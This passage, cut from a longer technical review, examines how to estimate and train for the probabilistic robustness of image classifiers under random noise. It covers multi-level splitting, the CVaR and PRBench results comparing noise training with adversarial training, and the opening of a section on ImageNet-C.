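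Taking the radius from the data removes the judgement about visibility, but someone still has to choose the norm, and that choice can change the strength of the test. On CIFAR-10, the L∞ noise at ε_min has a Euclidean length of 3.4. The pair of images that sets ε_min could be from 0.21 to 11.7 apart in L2, depending on how many of their values differ. An L2 version of MSCR could therefore use much weaker noise or noise nearly twice as strong.

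*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* rates a change to an image by how closely it follows directions that would alter that image's true class, instead of using a single radius. For machinery, Siedel and colleagues recommend testing on the corruptions expected in use when these are known. MSCR is a way to compare classifiers when those corruptions are unknown. It is a failure probability only if the noise in operation resembles uniform noise of radius ε_min.

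## Estimating how often noise breaks a single prediction

Noise accuracy and MSCR both average over a test set, so neither shows whether a 1% failure rate is spread evenly over all the images or comes from a few that always fail. With one noisy copy per image, both cases produce about 100 errors on 10,000 images. Testing a second noisy copy of each of those 100 images distinguishes the cases, because about one fails again if the failures are spread evenly, and all 100 do if the same images always fail.

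To find out how reliable a single prediction is, a tester has to estimate the failure probability of image x, τ = 1 − PR(x, ε), where PR(x, ε) is the probability that the network correctly classifies a noisy copy of x.

### How far plain sampling goes

The simplest estimate of τ is the share of n noisy copies that the network gets wrong. If it gets none wrong, the estimate is zero, but τ may still be positive. A network with failure probability τ survives n draws without an error with probability (1 − τ)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on τ with 95% confidence:

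τ ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n.

| Draws without a failure | 95% upper bound on τ |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| about 3 million | one in a million |

A single failure among the draws raises the number needed for the 1% bound from 299 to 473.

Measuring a small τ takes even more draws than bounding it. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives the relative error of plain sampling with n draws as √((1 − τ)/(nτ)). Reducing this error to 10% takes about 100/τ draws, or 10 million if τ is one in 100,000. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018), 5 million draws took about an hour on a CIFAR-100 network. At that speed, 10 million draws for each of 10,000 test images would take more than two years. Faster hardware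 reduces the time, but the number of draws still grows tenfold each time τ falls tenfold.

### Splitting a rare failure into common steps

Webb and colleagues used adaptive multi-level splitting, whose basic form dates from a 1951 study of particle transmission. The method needs a score for how close a noisy image is to failing. A classifier computes a number zᵢ for each class and picks the class with the largest. If c is the class it picks for the clean image, the score is

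s(x + δ) = max (zᵢ − z_c), taken over all classes i other than c.

The score is negative while class c has the highest output and reaches zero when another class's output equals it, which counts as a failure. Because c is the class the network predicts for the clean image, the method estimates how often noise changes that prediction. This rate equals τ if the network classifies the clean image correctly.

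The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw N noisy copies of the image uniformly from the Lp ball and compute their scores.
2. Set a level L₁ that only the top tenth of the scores reach.
3. Discard the other copies and refill the set to N by duplicating survivors at random.
4. Move each copy by M small random steps, rejecting any step that leaves the ball or takes the score below L₁.
5. Repeat from step 2 with a higher level each time, until at least a tenth of the copies have a score of zero or more.
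6. Multiply the fractions that reached each level.

The last step relies on the rule for conditional probabilities. With K levels, the last of which is zero,

τ = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) · … · P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L_{K−1}).

Suppose that the first four levels are −6, −4, −2.5 and −1, and that 30% of the copies above −1 reach zero. The estimate is then 0.1⁴ × 0.3, or 3 in 100,000. With N = 10,000, plain sampling would probably produce no failures, whereas splitting would base each of its five fractions on at least 1,000 copies. Without the random moves in step 4, the duplicates would add no information about the region above the level.

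Splitting takes about N·M·K passes through the network, where K, the number of levels, grows only with the logarithm of 1/τ. However, with N = 10,000 and M = 1,000, settings that Webb and colleagues used, each level takes 10 million passes. Plain sampling therefore needs fewer passes for failure probabilities down to about one in a million, if a relative error of 10% is enough. At one in a billion, plain sampling needs 100 billion passes and splitting about 90 million.

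### Agreement with plain sampling

Webb and colleagues first tested splitting on a small network with six inputs that predicted whether two cars would collide. Formal verification had already settled 500 questions about the network, finding violations in 172 cases and ruling them out in 328. Splitting found a violation in all 172 cases and returned zero for the other 328. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws missed eight of the rarest violations and took about three minutes per question, compared with about three seconds for splitting.

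They then tested image classifiers with uniform L∞ noise:

| Test set | Network | Plain draws per estimate | Time, plain | Time, splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and CIFAR-10 | Two hidden layers of 256 units | 5 billion | about 20 minutes | a few minutes |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet, about 2 million parameters | 5 million | about an hour | 5 to 15 minutes |

The experiments on the two smaller datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, used ten test images and a range of radii. Splitting's estimates matched those from plain sampling wherever failures were common enough for both methods to work, and they varied little over 30 repeated runs. On MNIST, splitting needed M = 250 steps per level for acceptable accuracy and 1,000 for high accuracy. It needed more on CIFAR-10, which has about four times as many input values.

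These comparisons can't confirm the smallest estimates, because even 5 billion draws measure τ to within 10% only when τ is at least about 2 in 100 million. For rarer failures, the evidence that the estimates are accurate is that they stabilized as M increased. Low variation between runs is not enough to show accuracy, because copies that move too little can produce the same bias every time. On the collision network, keeping a quarter or half of the copies at each level, instead of a tenth, biased the estimates for rare failures.

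### What an estimate of zero leaves open

If an image has no errors in its ball, the scores never reach zero and the basic algorithm never stops. Webb and colleagues therefore stop it when the running product falls below a threshold, and report an estimate of zero. In one experiment, the threshold was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰⁹. A positive estimate proves that errors exist, because it comes with actual noisy images that the network gets wrong, but an estimate of zero doesn't prove that there are none.

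In high dimensions, errors can be easy to find even when they occupy a share of the volume below the threshold. Suppose a network fails on an MNIST digit exactly when all 784 pixel values increase. Ignoring clipping, random noise does this with probability 2⁻⁷⁸⁴, about 10⁻²³⁶, so splitting would give an estimate of zero. An adversary could still break the prediction by brightening the whole picture imperceptibly. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that errors can occupy a region with volume below the threshold, or with no volume at all, and recommend other methods when there is an effective adversary.

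Splitting can also miss a larger error region. If the score does not reflect the region until a copy is almost inside it, the algorithm may discard all the copies moving toward it.

Webb and colleagues compared splitting with a formal verification method by Wong and Kolter, which computes a convex region containing every output that changes within the ball could produce. If the region contains no wrong answer, the image is certainly robust. Otherwise the image may still be robust, because the region can include outputs that the network never produces. The share of certified images is therefore a lower bound on the share with no errors in the ball, and the share for which splitting gives an estimate of zero is in principle an upper bound.

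The team applied both methods to 50 MNIST digits while training a small convolutional network to resist L∞ changes of up to 0.1. Verification ran out of memory at radii of 0.2 and 0.3, and at 0.1 during the first 31 epochs. Splitting worked at all three radii and showed that the network was already mostly robust at 0.1 before this training, that the training made it more robust at 0.2, and that robustness at 0.3 started to decline after about 20 epochs.

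### Newer estimators

Splitting needs only the network's outputs. Zhang and colleagues note that estimators from 2023 are more efficient because they also use the network's internals. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025), a guide to the field, describes later work that combines splitting for each image with plain sampling across images.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, replace the score with a learned one. A separate network turns each noisy image into a short list of numbers, and the score measures how close that list is to those of known failures. On 100 MNIST images, the team compared the estimates with a million plain draws per image:

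| Method | Mean failure rate | Mean error per image | Network evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling (reference) | 0.403% | – | – |
| Five versions of SCARCE | 0.402% to 0.403% | about 0.001 percentage points | 661,000 to 715,000 |
| Traditional splitting | 0.964% | 0.57 percentage points | 447,000 |

The traditional version's estimate was more than twice the true failure rate. The SCARCE team attributes this to a badly set threshold taken from an earlier tool. Splitting itself is probably not the cause, since Webb and colleagues had used it to get results that matched plain sampling on MNIST. Failures at a rate of 0.4% are common enough that about 25,000 plain draws would measure the rate to within 10% for one image. The MNIST test therefore doesn't cover the very rare failures for which splitting is most useful. Building the learned score also requires examples of failures, which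 are hard to collect when they are very rare.

All these methods assume that the tester knows the noise distribution. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) argues that testers seldom know it in practice and proposes learning a conservative noise distribution instead.

### From one image to the whole network

Wang, Webb and Rainforth extended the failure probability of one image to a whole network. Their total statistical robustness metric is

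TSRM = E[ P( f(x + δ) ≠ y ) ],

where the expectation runs over all images x and true classes y that the network might meet. On a test set, it is estimated by 1 minus noise accuracy.

Rare failures barely affect the average, so even a tenfold error in τ for an image that fails once in a million draws hardly matters. Images that fail often contribute most to the average, and errors in their individual estimates largely cancel out. With one draw for each of 10,000 images and a noise accuracy of 90%, the sampling error is at most about 0.3 percentage points.

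In their main experiment, first released in 2019, Wang and colleagues trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 in four ways, with five runs each. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on training images, then on test images. All noise and attacks are L∞:

| Tested with | Ordinary training | Noise training, 8/255 | Noise training, about 25/255 | PGD training, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
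| Clean images | 98.7 / 92.9 | 98.0 / 92.2 | 93.7 / 87.9 | 96.3 / 88.1 |
| Noise, 8/255 | 94.9 / 89.4 | 98.1 / 92.4 | 94.1 / 88.1 | 96.3 / 88.1 |
| Noise, about 25/255 | 60.0 / 57.6 | 79.9 / 76.0 | 95.6 / 89.9 | 94.9 / 86.1 |
| PGD attack, 8/255 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.2 / 0.2 | 3.1 / 3.0 | 67.3 / 40.1 |

Robustness to noise carried over to new images about as well as clean accuracy did. The gap between training and test accuracy was 2 to 9 points under noise and 6 to 8 points without it. For the PGD-trained network under attack, the gap was 27 points. Theory also suggests a larger gap under attack, but doesn't prove it. The complexity term in the bound on this gap grows only logarithmically for random noise but at least in proportion to √d for worst-case loss, and a large complexity term allows a large gap without guaranteeing one.

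The training noise doesn't have to match the test noise exactly. On MNIST, a network trained with Cauchy noise, which has very heavy tails, was also reasonably robust to uniform L∞ noise.

### Counting the images that rarely fail

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, proposed the measure that PRBench also reports, the share of test images whose failure probability stays within a limit ρ:

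ProbAcc(ρ) = (1/N) Σ 1{ P( f(x + δ) = y ) ≥ 1 − ρ }.

At ρ = 0.5, an image passes if the network is right on at least half the noisy copies. The test becomes stricter as ρ falls. At ρ = 0, it allows errors only on a set of inputs with zero volume, which is almost the adversarial requirement of no errors at all.

Most of the tightening happens extremely close to zero. A linear classifier shows this well. For L2 noise with ε = 0.5 on a CIFAR image, a correctly classified image passes if its distance from the decision boundary is at least:

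| Tolerance ρ | Required distance |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.012 |
| 0.01 | 0.021 |
| 0.000001 | 0.043 |
| 0 | 0.5 |

Even with a tolerance ρ of one in a million, the required distance is less than a tenth of the worst-case distance. It would reach 0.25, half the worst-case distance, only if ρ were about 10⁻¹⁹⁴.

Robey and colleagues prove that, for two classes with Gaussian distributions, the accuracy a linear classifier must give up for robustness shrinks in proportion to 1/√d for any fixed ρ above zero. At ρ = 0, this loss of accuracy does not vanish as d grows.

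Because the failure probability is estimated from a sample, an image can also pass the test when its true failure probability is above the limit. With 100 draws per image, the number Robey and colleagues used on MNIST, an image passes at ρ = 0.01 if it fails on at most one draw. An image with a true failure probability of 2%, twice the tolerance, still passes about 40% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that one image meets the limit would take 299 draws without a failure. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) criticises such guarantees for adding a confidence level to a probability about another probability, and argues for a cleaner definition of robustness.

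### Training on the worst draws

ProbAcc can't serve directly as a training objective because it jumps as images cross the limit. Robey and colleagues instead minimise the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. For each training image, CVaR is the average loss over the worst fraction ρ of noisy copies. Suppose five copies have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 3.0. Ordinary noise training would minimise their average, 0.8. With ρ = 0.4, CVaR is the average of the worst two, 1.8, and with ρ = 0.2 it is the largest loss, 3.0.

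The training algorithm avoids sorting the losses by using the formula

CVaR = min over α of { α + E[ max(loss − α, 0) ] / ρ }.

The best α is the loss that only a fraction ρ of the copies exceed. For each image, the algorithm draws 20 noisy copies, adjusts α by gradient steps, and updates the network using only the copies whose loss exceeds α.

The team tested this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and uniform L∞ noise of radius 8/255. DALE is another form of adversarial training, and all figures are percentages:

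| Training | Clean | Noise accuracy | PGD attack | ProbAcc(0.1) | ProbAcc(0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4 | 91.3 | 1.3 | 86.4 | 79.2 |
| Noise | 94.2 | 91.2 | 1.1 | 86.4 | 79.2 |
| PGD | 84.4 | 84.2 | 47.1 | 83.2 | 82.3 |
| DALE | 84.8 | 84.7 | 50.0 | 83.8 | 82.9 |
| CVaR | 93.8 | 93.8 | 0.7 | 91.5 | 88.6 |

The ordinary network misclassifies 9% of noisy copies, but 21% of images exceed the 1% failure limit. For the PGD-trained network, the figures are 16% and 18%, so most of its errors come from images it gets wrong nearly every time.

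CVaR training had the best ProbAcc and kept almost all the clean accuracy. At ρ = 0.01, it led the next-best method, DALE, by 5.7 points on CIFAR-10 (reported in the paper as more than six). Its leads at the same ρ were smaller on SVHN (91.7%, compared with 89.9% for noise training) and MNIST (98.5%, compared with 98.3% for PGD training). It offered little protection against attacks, with 0.7% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 and 3.1% on SVHN. Lowering ρ in training improved accuracy under attack but reduced clean accuracy.

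The gain may not come from the focus on the worst draws, because the noise-training baseline looks unusually weak. Noise training had almost no effect in this experiment, whereas Wang and colleagues' noise-trained network was as accurate under noise of the same radius as on clean images. The later benchmark by Zhang and colleagues offers a broader comparison.

Robey and colleagues also tried values of ρ up to 4 in training and found that larger values often gave a higher ProbAcc, perhaps because training was unstable at small values. Once ρ exceeds 1, the gradient steps keep lowering α until every copy counts toward the loss, and the method becomes noise training with 20 copies per image. They claim that the method takes much less computation than adversarial training with ten PGD steps, but it is hard to see how it could with 20 copies.

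In *Robustness between the worst and average case*, Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021) define a range of measures between average and worst-case loss by taking an Lq norm of the loss over random noise, (E[loss^q])^(1/q). At q = 1 this is the average loss, and as q grows it approaches the worst case. Plain sampling underestimates it at large q because it rarely finds the highest losses, so they use a sampler that gradually follows the gradient towards them. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at an L∞ radius of 0.03 and q = 1,000, plain sampling gave 1.2 and their sampler 5.0, while a PGD attack reached 18.1. The choice of q can change which network looks better. A noise-trained network had a lower loss than a PGD-trained one at q = 10 (0.55 against 0.73) but a higher one at q = 100 (1.49 against 0.74). Unlike ρ, q doesn't correspond to a failure rate that a user could decide to accept.

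## Networks trained for the worst case compared with networks trained on noise

In the experiment by Robey and colleagues, more images had a failure rate below 1% after PGD training than after noise training, although PGD searches for the worst change instead of sampling random ones. Adversarial training might therefore also prepare a network well for random noise. PRBench, which Zhang and colleagues released in November 2025, tests this idea on 229 networks.

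### How PRBench compares training methods

The benchmark covers 13 training methods, seven datasets and ten architectures, from a four-layer network for MNIST to ViT-Large, a pretrained transformer with 307 million parameters. During training, noise and worst-case changes stay within an L∞ radius of 8/255 (about 0.03), except on MNIST, where the radius is 0.3. Zhang and colleagues measure PR at radii of 0.03, 0.08, 0.1 and 0.12, with 100 noisy copies of each test image. On CIFAR-10, uniform noise at these radii has Euclidean lengths of 1.0, 2.6, 3.2 and 3.8, so the strongest test noise is almost four times as strong as the training noise.

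Four of the methods train on random noise. Three use uniform, Gaussian or Laplace noise, and the fourth, CVaR training, concentrates on the noisy copies with the highest loss.

The adversarial methods differ in how they search for a harmful change and what they do with it:

- PGD training searches for the change that most increases the loss, and trains on the changed image.
- TRADES trains on the clean image and adds a penalty if the change alters the predicted class probabilities. MART trains on the changed image, with a similar penalty that counts for more when the network is unsure of the correct class.
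- ALP and CLP penalise the squared difference between the outputs for the clean and changed images. ALP otherwise trains on the changed image and CLP on the clean one.
- KL-PGD, which the PRBench team added, searches for the change that most alters the predicted probabilities, as TRADES does, and trains on the changed image, as PGD training does.

AT-PR uses a worst-case search to improve PR. For each training image, it runs PGD from several starting points to find five misclassified versions. From each one, it follows the gradient to the nearest decision boundary and measures the distance. It then trains on the version farthest from a boundary, because that one should lie in the largest region of errors. Correcting a large region should improve PR more than correcting a small one that random noise would rarely hit.

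The team measures adversarial robustness with PGD at 10 and 20 steps, the C&W attack (which tries to raise a wrong class's output above the correct one's) and AutoAttack, the set of four attacks used for the RobustBench leaderboard.

### Results on CIFAR-10

These are the results for ResNet-18 with uniform test noise, in percent except for the last column:

| Training | Clean accuracy | PR at 0.03 | PR at 0.08 | PR at 0.12 | AutoAttack | Seconds per epoch |
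|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9 | 97.6 | 76.2 | 47.1 | 0.0 | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.2 | 99.1 | 90.9 | 70.5 | 0.0 | 3 |
| Gaussian noise | 93.3 | 99.4 | 96.2 | 85.3 | – | – |
| CVaR | 89.9 | 98.7 | 87.8 | 68.3 | 0.0 | 61 |
| PGD | 83.8 | 99.6 | 97.9 | 94.9 | 46.3 | 30 |
| TRADES | 83.3 | 99.6 | 97.7 | 94.6 | 49.0 | 25 |
| KL-PGD | 87.6 | 99.6 | 97.9 | 94.7 | 44.8 | 27 |
| AT-PR | 86.4 | 99.7 | 98.1 | 95.5 | 44.0 | 160 |

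The adversarially trained networks have the highest PR at every radius, and their lead grows as the noise increases. They are also the only networks with any accuracy under AutoAttack. But they lose 7 to 12 points of clean accuracy and take about ten times as long to train. AT-PR has the best PR but takes five times as long as PGD training. CVaR training takes twice as long as PGD training, although Robey and colleagues claimed it needs considerably less computation.

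Networks trained on noise have a smaller gap between their results on training and test images. At a radius of 0.03, the gap in PR is 4.8 points for uniform noise training, 6.2 for ordinary training and 11.4 for PGD training. Under a 20-step PGD attack, the gap for the PGD-trained network is 25 points. The PR gaps must include misclassified images, which the PR figures in the table exclude. The table gives the PGD-trained network a PR of 99.6% on test images, so an 11-point gap would put its PR on training images above 100%.

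Zhang and colleagues support this result with a theoretical bound on the gap. For adversarial training, the bound has an extra term that grows with the radius and doesn't shrink as the training set grows. This allows a larger gap but doesn't prove that there is one. The small gap for noise training also depends on the noise being weak. The uniform training noise in PRBench has a standard deviation of only 0.018. Ford and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on much stronger Gaussian noise. With a standard deviation of 0.15, the networks got 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but 77.5% on noisy test images. At 0.25, the figures were 99.4% and 62.2%, a gap of 37 points.

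### Is probabilistic robustness free?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness (PR) "for free". They propose a deliberately bold hypothesis that there may be little practical need for separate PR training methods. They caution that this hypothesis reflects their current evaluation setting and doesn't make such methods obsolete.

The PR figures behind this claim cover only the images that each network classifies correctly without noise. The 94.9% for PGD training is an average over 84 of every 100 test images, while the 70.5% for uniform noise training is an average over 94. The team wants to give no credit for being "robustly wrong", but PR compares each prediction with the true class, so an image that stays wrong would score 0 even if the average included it. The team also quotes another paper's view that a misclassified image should have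 a robustness of 0. Applying that rule would mean counting these images as zeros, which is the same as multiplying PR by clean accuracy.

The product is a lower bound on noise accuracy, because it counts every noisy copy of a misclassified image as wrong. PRBench does not report it, but the published figures for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 give:

| Training | Radius 0.03 | Radius 0.08 | Radius 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
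| Ordinary | 92.6% | 72.3% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 93.3% | 85.6% | 66.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 92.8% | 89.8% | 79.6% |
| PGD | 83.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| KL-PGD | 87.2% | 85.7% | 82.9% |
| AT-PR | 86.1% | 84.7% | 82.4% |

At 0.03, PGD training comes last, 9 points behind ordinary training. At 0.08, Gaussian noise training is more accurate than every adversarial method. At 0.12, it ties with PGD training, and KL-PGD and AT-PR are about 3 points ahead of both. True noise accuracy is somewhat higher than these figures because noise corrects some wrong predictions. This difference was tiny for the PGD-trained network of Robey and colleagues at 8/255, but at 0.12 it could be large enough to separate Gaussian noise training from PGD training.

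The choice of images also affects the comparison with CVaR training. Zhang and colleagues criticise Robey and colleagues for including misclassified images in ProbAcc, the share of images whose failure rate stays within a limit. Multiplying PRBench's ProbAcc by clean accuracy puts those images back and makes the two studies comparable. For a limit of 1%, the same architecture and the same radius, the results are:

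| Training | Robey and colleagues | PRBench, all images |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 79.2% | 89.4% |
| PGD | 82.3% | 82.2% |
| CVaR | 88.6% | 83.2% |

The PGD results in PRBench and the original CVaR study are almost identical, but noise training scores 10 points higher in PRBench. That higher score beats CVaR training's score in either study, so CVaR's original lead over noise training was probably due to a weak noise-training baseline.

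Results on other datasets and architectures vary more. At a radius of 0.12, PGD training has a higher PR than uniform noise training in every row below, but clean accuracy times PR often favours noise training:

| Dataset and network | Ordinary | Uniform noise | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 44.6% | 66.4% | 79.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-Large | 86.7% | 89.1% | 85.6% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 16.9% | 30.4% | 51.7% |
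| CINIC-10, ResNet-18 | 1.1% | 18.0% | 60.8% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 89.8% | 92.9% | 88.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 45.7% | 48.7% | 46.4% |
| ImageNet-50, ResNet-18 | 69.9% | 70.3% | 58.8% |

PGD training comes out ahead where noise makes most of an ordinary network's predictions wrong. Where the ordinary network still classifies noisy images fairly well, PGD training loses more in clean accuracy than it gains in PR. Clean accuracy falls by almost 17 points on ImageNet-50, a 50-class subset of ImageNet. Noise training's lead on Tiny ImageNet is small enough that corrected predictions could reverse it. The figure for ordinary training on CINIC-10 is hard to explain, because a network that gave every noisy image the same label would still get about 10% of them right.

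Adversarial training also provides probabilistic robustness (PR), so someone who needs adversarial robustness anyway gives up nothing more to get it. But this training lowers accuracy even on images with no noise, which is a drawback for someone who expects only random noise.

### Stronger training noise

Networks trained on noise are at a disadvantage at the larger radii because their training noise is much weaker than the test noise. A developer who expects noise at a radius of 0.1 can train on noise of that strength.

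Wang, Webb and Rainforth trained a WideResNet-28-10 on uniform noise of about 25/255, or 0.1. It was 89.9% accurate at that noise level, about 4 points more than their PGD-trained network, with almost the same clean accuracy. PRBench's networks of the same architecture score at least 84.0% at 0.1 with PGD training and at least 79.4% with noise training. The training recipes differ between the studies, but Wang and colleagues compared their two networks within a single study. PRBench therefore shows that adversarial training copes better than noise training with noise much stronger than anything in training, but it leaves out the simplest alternative, which is to train on noise as strong as the test noise.

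The strength of the noise also matters when comparing its different shapes. PRBench's Gaussian noise appears to be stronger than its uniform noise at the same nominal radius. The team confines all noise to the L∞ ball. If it draws Gaussian values with a standard deviation of ε and clips them at ±ε, the noise has a Euclidean length of about 0.72·ε√d, compared with 0.58·ε√d for uniform noise. Gaussian noise at 0.08 would then be as long as uniform noise at 0.1, and the PR figures for CIFAR-10 match closely:

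| Training | PR, uniform noise at 0.1 | PR, Gaussian noise at 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61.7% | 61.9% |
| Uniform noise | 82.3% | 82.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 92.1% | 92.2% |
| PGD | 96.6% | 96.7% |

This supports the view that a network's errors depend mainly on the Euclidean length of the noise, at least when the noise changes every pixel value. It also suggests that training on Gaussian noise works better than training on uniform noise partly because the Gaussian noise is longer.

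### Does robustness carry over in both directions?

In 2019, Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training also improved robustness to noise, and that training on Gaussian noise also improved robustness to adversarial perturbations. On CIFAR-10, both methods increased the noise level at which a typical image was misclassified 1% of the time, and both increased the distance from an image to its nearest error. Noise training had the larger effect on the noise level, and adversarial training had the larger effect on the distance. However, the accuracy of noise-trained networks under attack is about zero in PRBench and at most 3% in the experiments by Wang and colleagues and Robey and colleagues. Robey and colleagues therefore describe noise augmentation as insufficient even against small perturbations.

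Much of the conflict disappears when the two directions are considered separately. Adversarial training usually helps a lot against random noise, as all these studies found for CIFAR-10. Noise training helps much less against attacks, and the linear formula shows why. Uniform noise at 8/255 has a standard deviation of 0.018 per pixel value. If an image fails under this noise 1% of the time, the formula puts the nearest error at a distance of 0.042. At a failure rate of one in a million, the distance is still only 0.086. If the classifier weights all pixel values equally, an L∞ adversary has to change each value by about 0.2 of a brightness step in the first case and 0.4 in the second. An attack at 8/255 can change each value by eight steps, so it succeeds in both cases.

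Noise size accounts for more of the difference. Ford and colleagues drew the standard deviation of their training noise from between 0 and 0.4, so their average noise vector was about 11 times as long as in PRBench. If an image is misclassified 1% of the time under noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, its nearest error is about 0.47 away in L2, just under the usual attack limit of 0.5. The nearest error in L∞ is still only about two brightness steps away.

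Whether noise training helps also depends on how robustness is measured. It can increase Ford and colleagues' average distance to the nearest error without changing accuracy under attack at a fixed radius. The average distance rises even if the errors move only slightly farther away, but accuracy stays at zero until they move beyond the fixed radius, as in the example with 0.2 and 0.4 brightness steps.

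Adversarial training usually protects against noise, but MNIST can be an exception, as with Ford and colleagues' network that seemed to apply a threshold to each pixel. In a milder example from PRBench, a PGD-trained MNIST network and one trained on Laplace noise both have a PR of about 99.8% under Gaussian noise at the training radius of 0.3. At 0.45, PR falls to 90.4% for the PGD-trained network and 99.5% for the other.

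### Noise as a check on adversarial defences

A noise test can expose a defence that only makes gradients useless to an attacker, because random sampling needs no gradients. A defence that moved misclassified inputs farther from an image would usually also lower the error rate under random noise.

Ford and colleagues tested broken ImageNet defences that tried to remove the harmful change before classification, for example by using fewer brightness levels, JPEG compression, denoising, or random resizing and padding. None made the network more accurate in Gaussian noise, whereas training on such noise did. Ford and colleagues argued that researchers should be highly skeptical of any defence that improves Lp robustness but shows no gain under other kinds of image change.

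PRBench's results for CVaR training, a newer method, show how a low PR could indicate that PGD overstates a network's adversarial robustness. The CIFAR-10 network has an accuracy of 41.8% under a 10-step PGD attack and 33.5% with 20 steps, but the C&W attack reduces its accuracy to zero. Its PR at radius 0.12 is 68.3%, slightly below the 70.5% of the uniform-noise network, which has almost no accuracy under PGD. Networks that withstand AutoAttack have a PR of 93% or more at this radius, so the CVaR network's low PR is a reason to try other attacks. Robey and colleagues' own CVaR network had only 0.7% accuracy under PGD, so the apparent robustness in PRBench may depend on details of the training.

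Poor performance under random noise is a warning that a network may not be adversarially robust, but it is not conclusive, as Ford and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network shows. Good performance does not establish adversarial robustness, since the network trained on uniform noise improves greatly under noise and still fails every AutoAttack test.

### A 2026 method

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, two of whom also worked on PRBench, tried to improve on AT-PR in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026). Their method, PAT, finds misclassified images by taking gradient steps and adding random noise at each one, which produces a variety of harmful changes instead of only the worst. PAT also gives slightly less weight to images with a very high loss so that they don't dominate training.

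On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the results were:

| Training | Clean accuracy | PR at 0.12 | PR at 0.2 | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 82.0% | 92.6% | 77.0% | 45.8% |
| AT-PR | 80.3% | 92.8% | 78.2% | 40.6% |
| PAT | 82.4% | 93.4% | 80.6% | 32.5% |

Compared with PGD training, PAT raises PR by about 1 point at 0.12 and 4 points at 0.2, but lowers accuracy under attack by 13 points. AT-PR has lower clean accuracy than PGD training here, while PRBench reports the opposite, so AT-PR's advantage in clean accuracy may depend on the training setup.

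The weighting seems too weak to explain much of the gain. With the suggested setting, an image with a loss of 10 gets a weight only 1% lower than one with a loss of 0. Yet removing the weights lowered PR at 0.2 by 3 points for a wide residual network on CIFAR-100, though a difference of that size may be due to chance in training.

The comparison has no noise-trained network, although the theory behind PAT leads directly to noise training. The method is based on a lower bound for PR, which the paper expresses through the divergence between two probability distributions. Writing out the definitions simplifies the bound to

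PR ≥ 1 − E[loss] / m,

where the average runs over images with added Gaussian noise and m is the smallest loss that any misclassified image can have. For the usual cross-entropy loss, m is at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69, because the network gives the correct class a probability of at most one half whenever it makes an error. The way to raise this bound is to lower the average loss under Gaussian noise, which is exactly what Gaussian noise training does. A noise-trained baseline would show whether PAT's search for misclassified images adds anything.

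### Why does adversarial training help against noise?

The linear formula suggests a simple explanation: adversarial training moves the nearest errors away, so random noise reaches them less often. This fits the large difference between ordinary and adversarial training in PRBench, but not the differences among the networks trained with a worst-case search. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, their order by PR is almost the reverse of their order under AutoAttack:

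| Training | AutoAttack | PR at 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| CLP | 49.1% | 94.5% |
| TRADES | 49.0% | 94.6% |
| ALP | 48.4% | 93.2% |
| MART | 46.9% | 93.9% |
| PGD | 46.3% | 94.9% |
| KL-PGD | 44.8% | 94.7% |
| AT-PR | 44.0% | 95.5% |

The differences are small, and the results tables don't show how much the results vary between training runs, so the reversed order may be partly chance. Even so, a network with more worst-case robustness doesn't necessarily have a higher PR.

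Adversarial training may also help by making a network less sensitive to fine detail in general, which would reduce both clean accuracy and errors on noisy images. Another possible reason is that it trains on larger changes. At 8/255, a worst-case change to a CIFAR image can have a Euclidean length of 1.74, compared with 1.00 for uniform noise of the same radius. PRBench can't separate these effects because its training methods differ in the size and direction of the changes and in the loss function all at once. Training a network on uniform noise with a radius of 0.054, which also has a length of 1.74, would show how much of the benefit comes from the size of the changes alone.

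## Does Lp noise predict robustness to blur, fog and other realistic damage?

Random Lp noise changes each pixel value more or less independently of its neighbours, while realistic damage often changes neighbouring pixels together. Fog lightens whole regions of a picture, and a moving camera smears every edge in the same direction. A network could be robust to one kind of change but not the other, so researchers have to test both. Most of them use ImageNet-C or one of its smaller versions to test realistic damage.

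### How ImageNet-C works

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by applying 15 simulated corruptions to the ImageNet validation images:

| Category | Types |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each of the 15 types has five severities, which makes 75 versions of every image. The types imitate damage that occurs in real pictures. For example, Gaussian noise can appear in low light, and bit errors can cause impulse noise. Developers can tune a method on four extra types (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) without using the main 15.

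The score compares a network with AlexNet, an early deep network from 2012. For a corruption type c, the corruption error is

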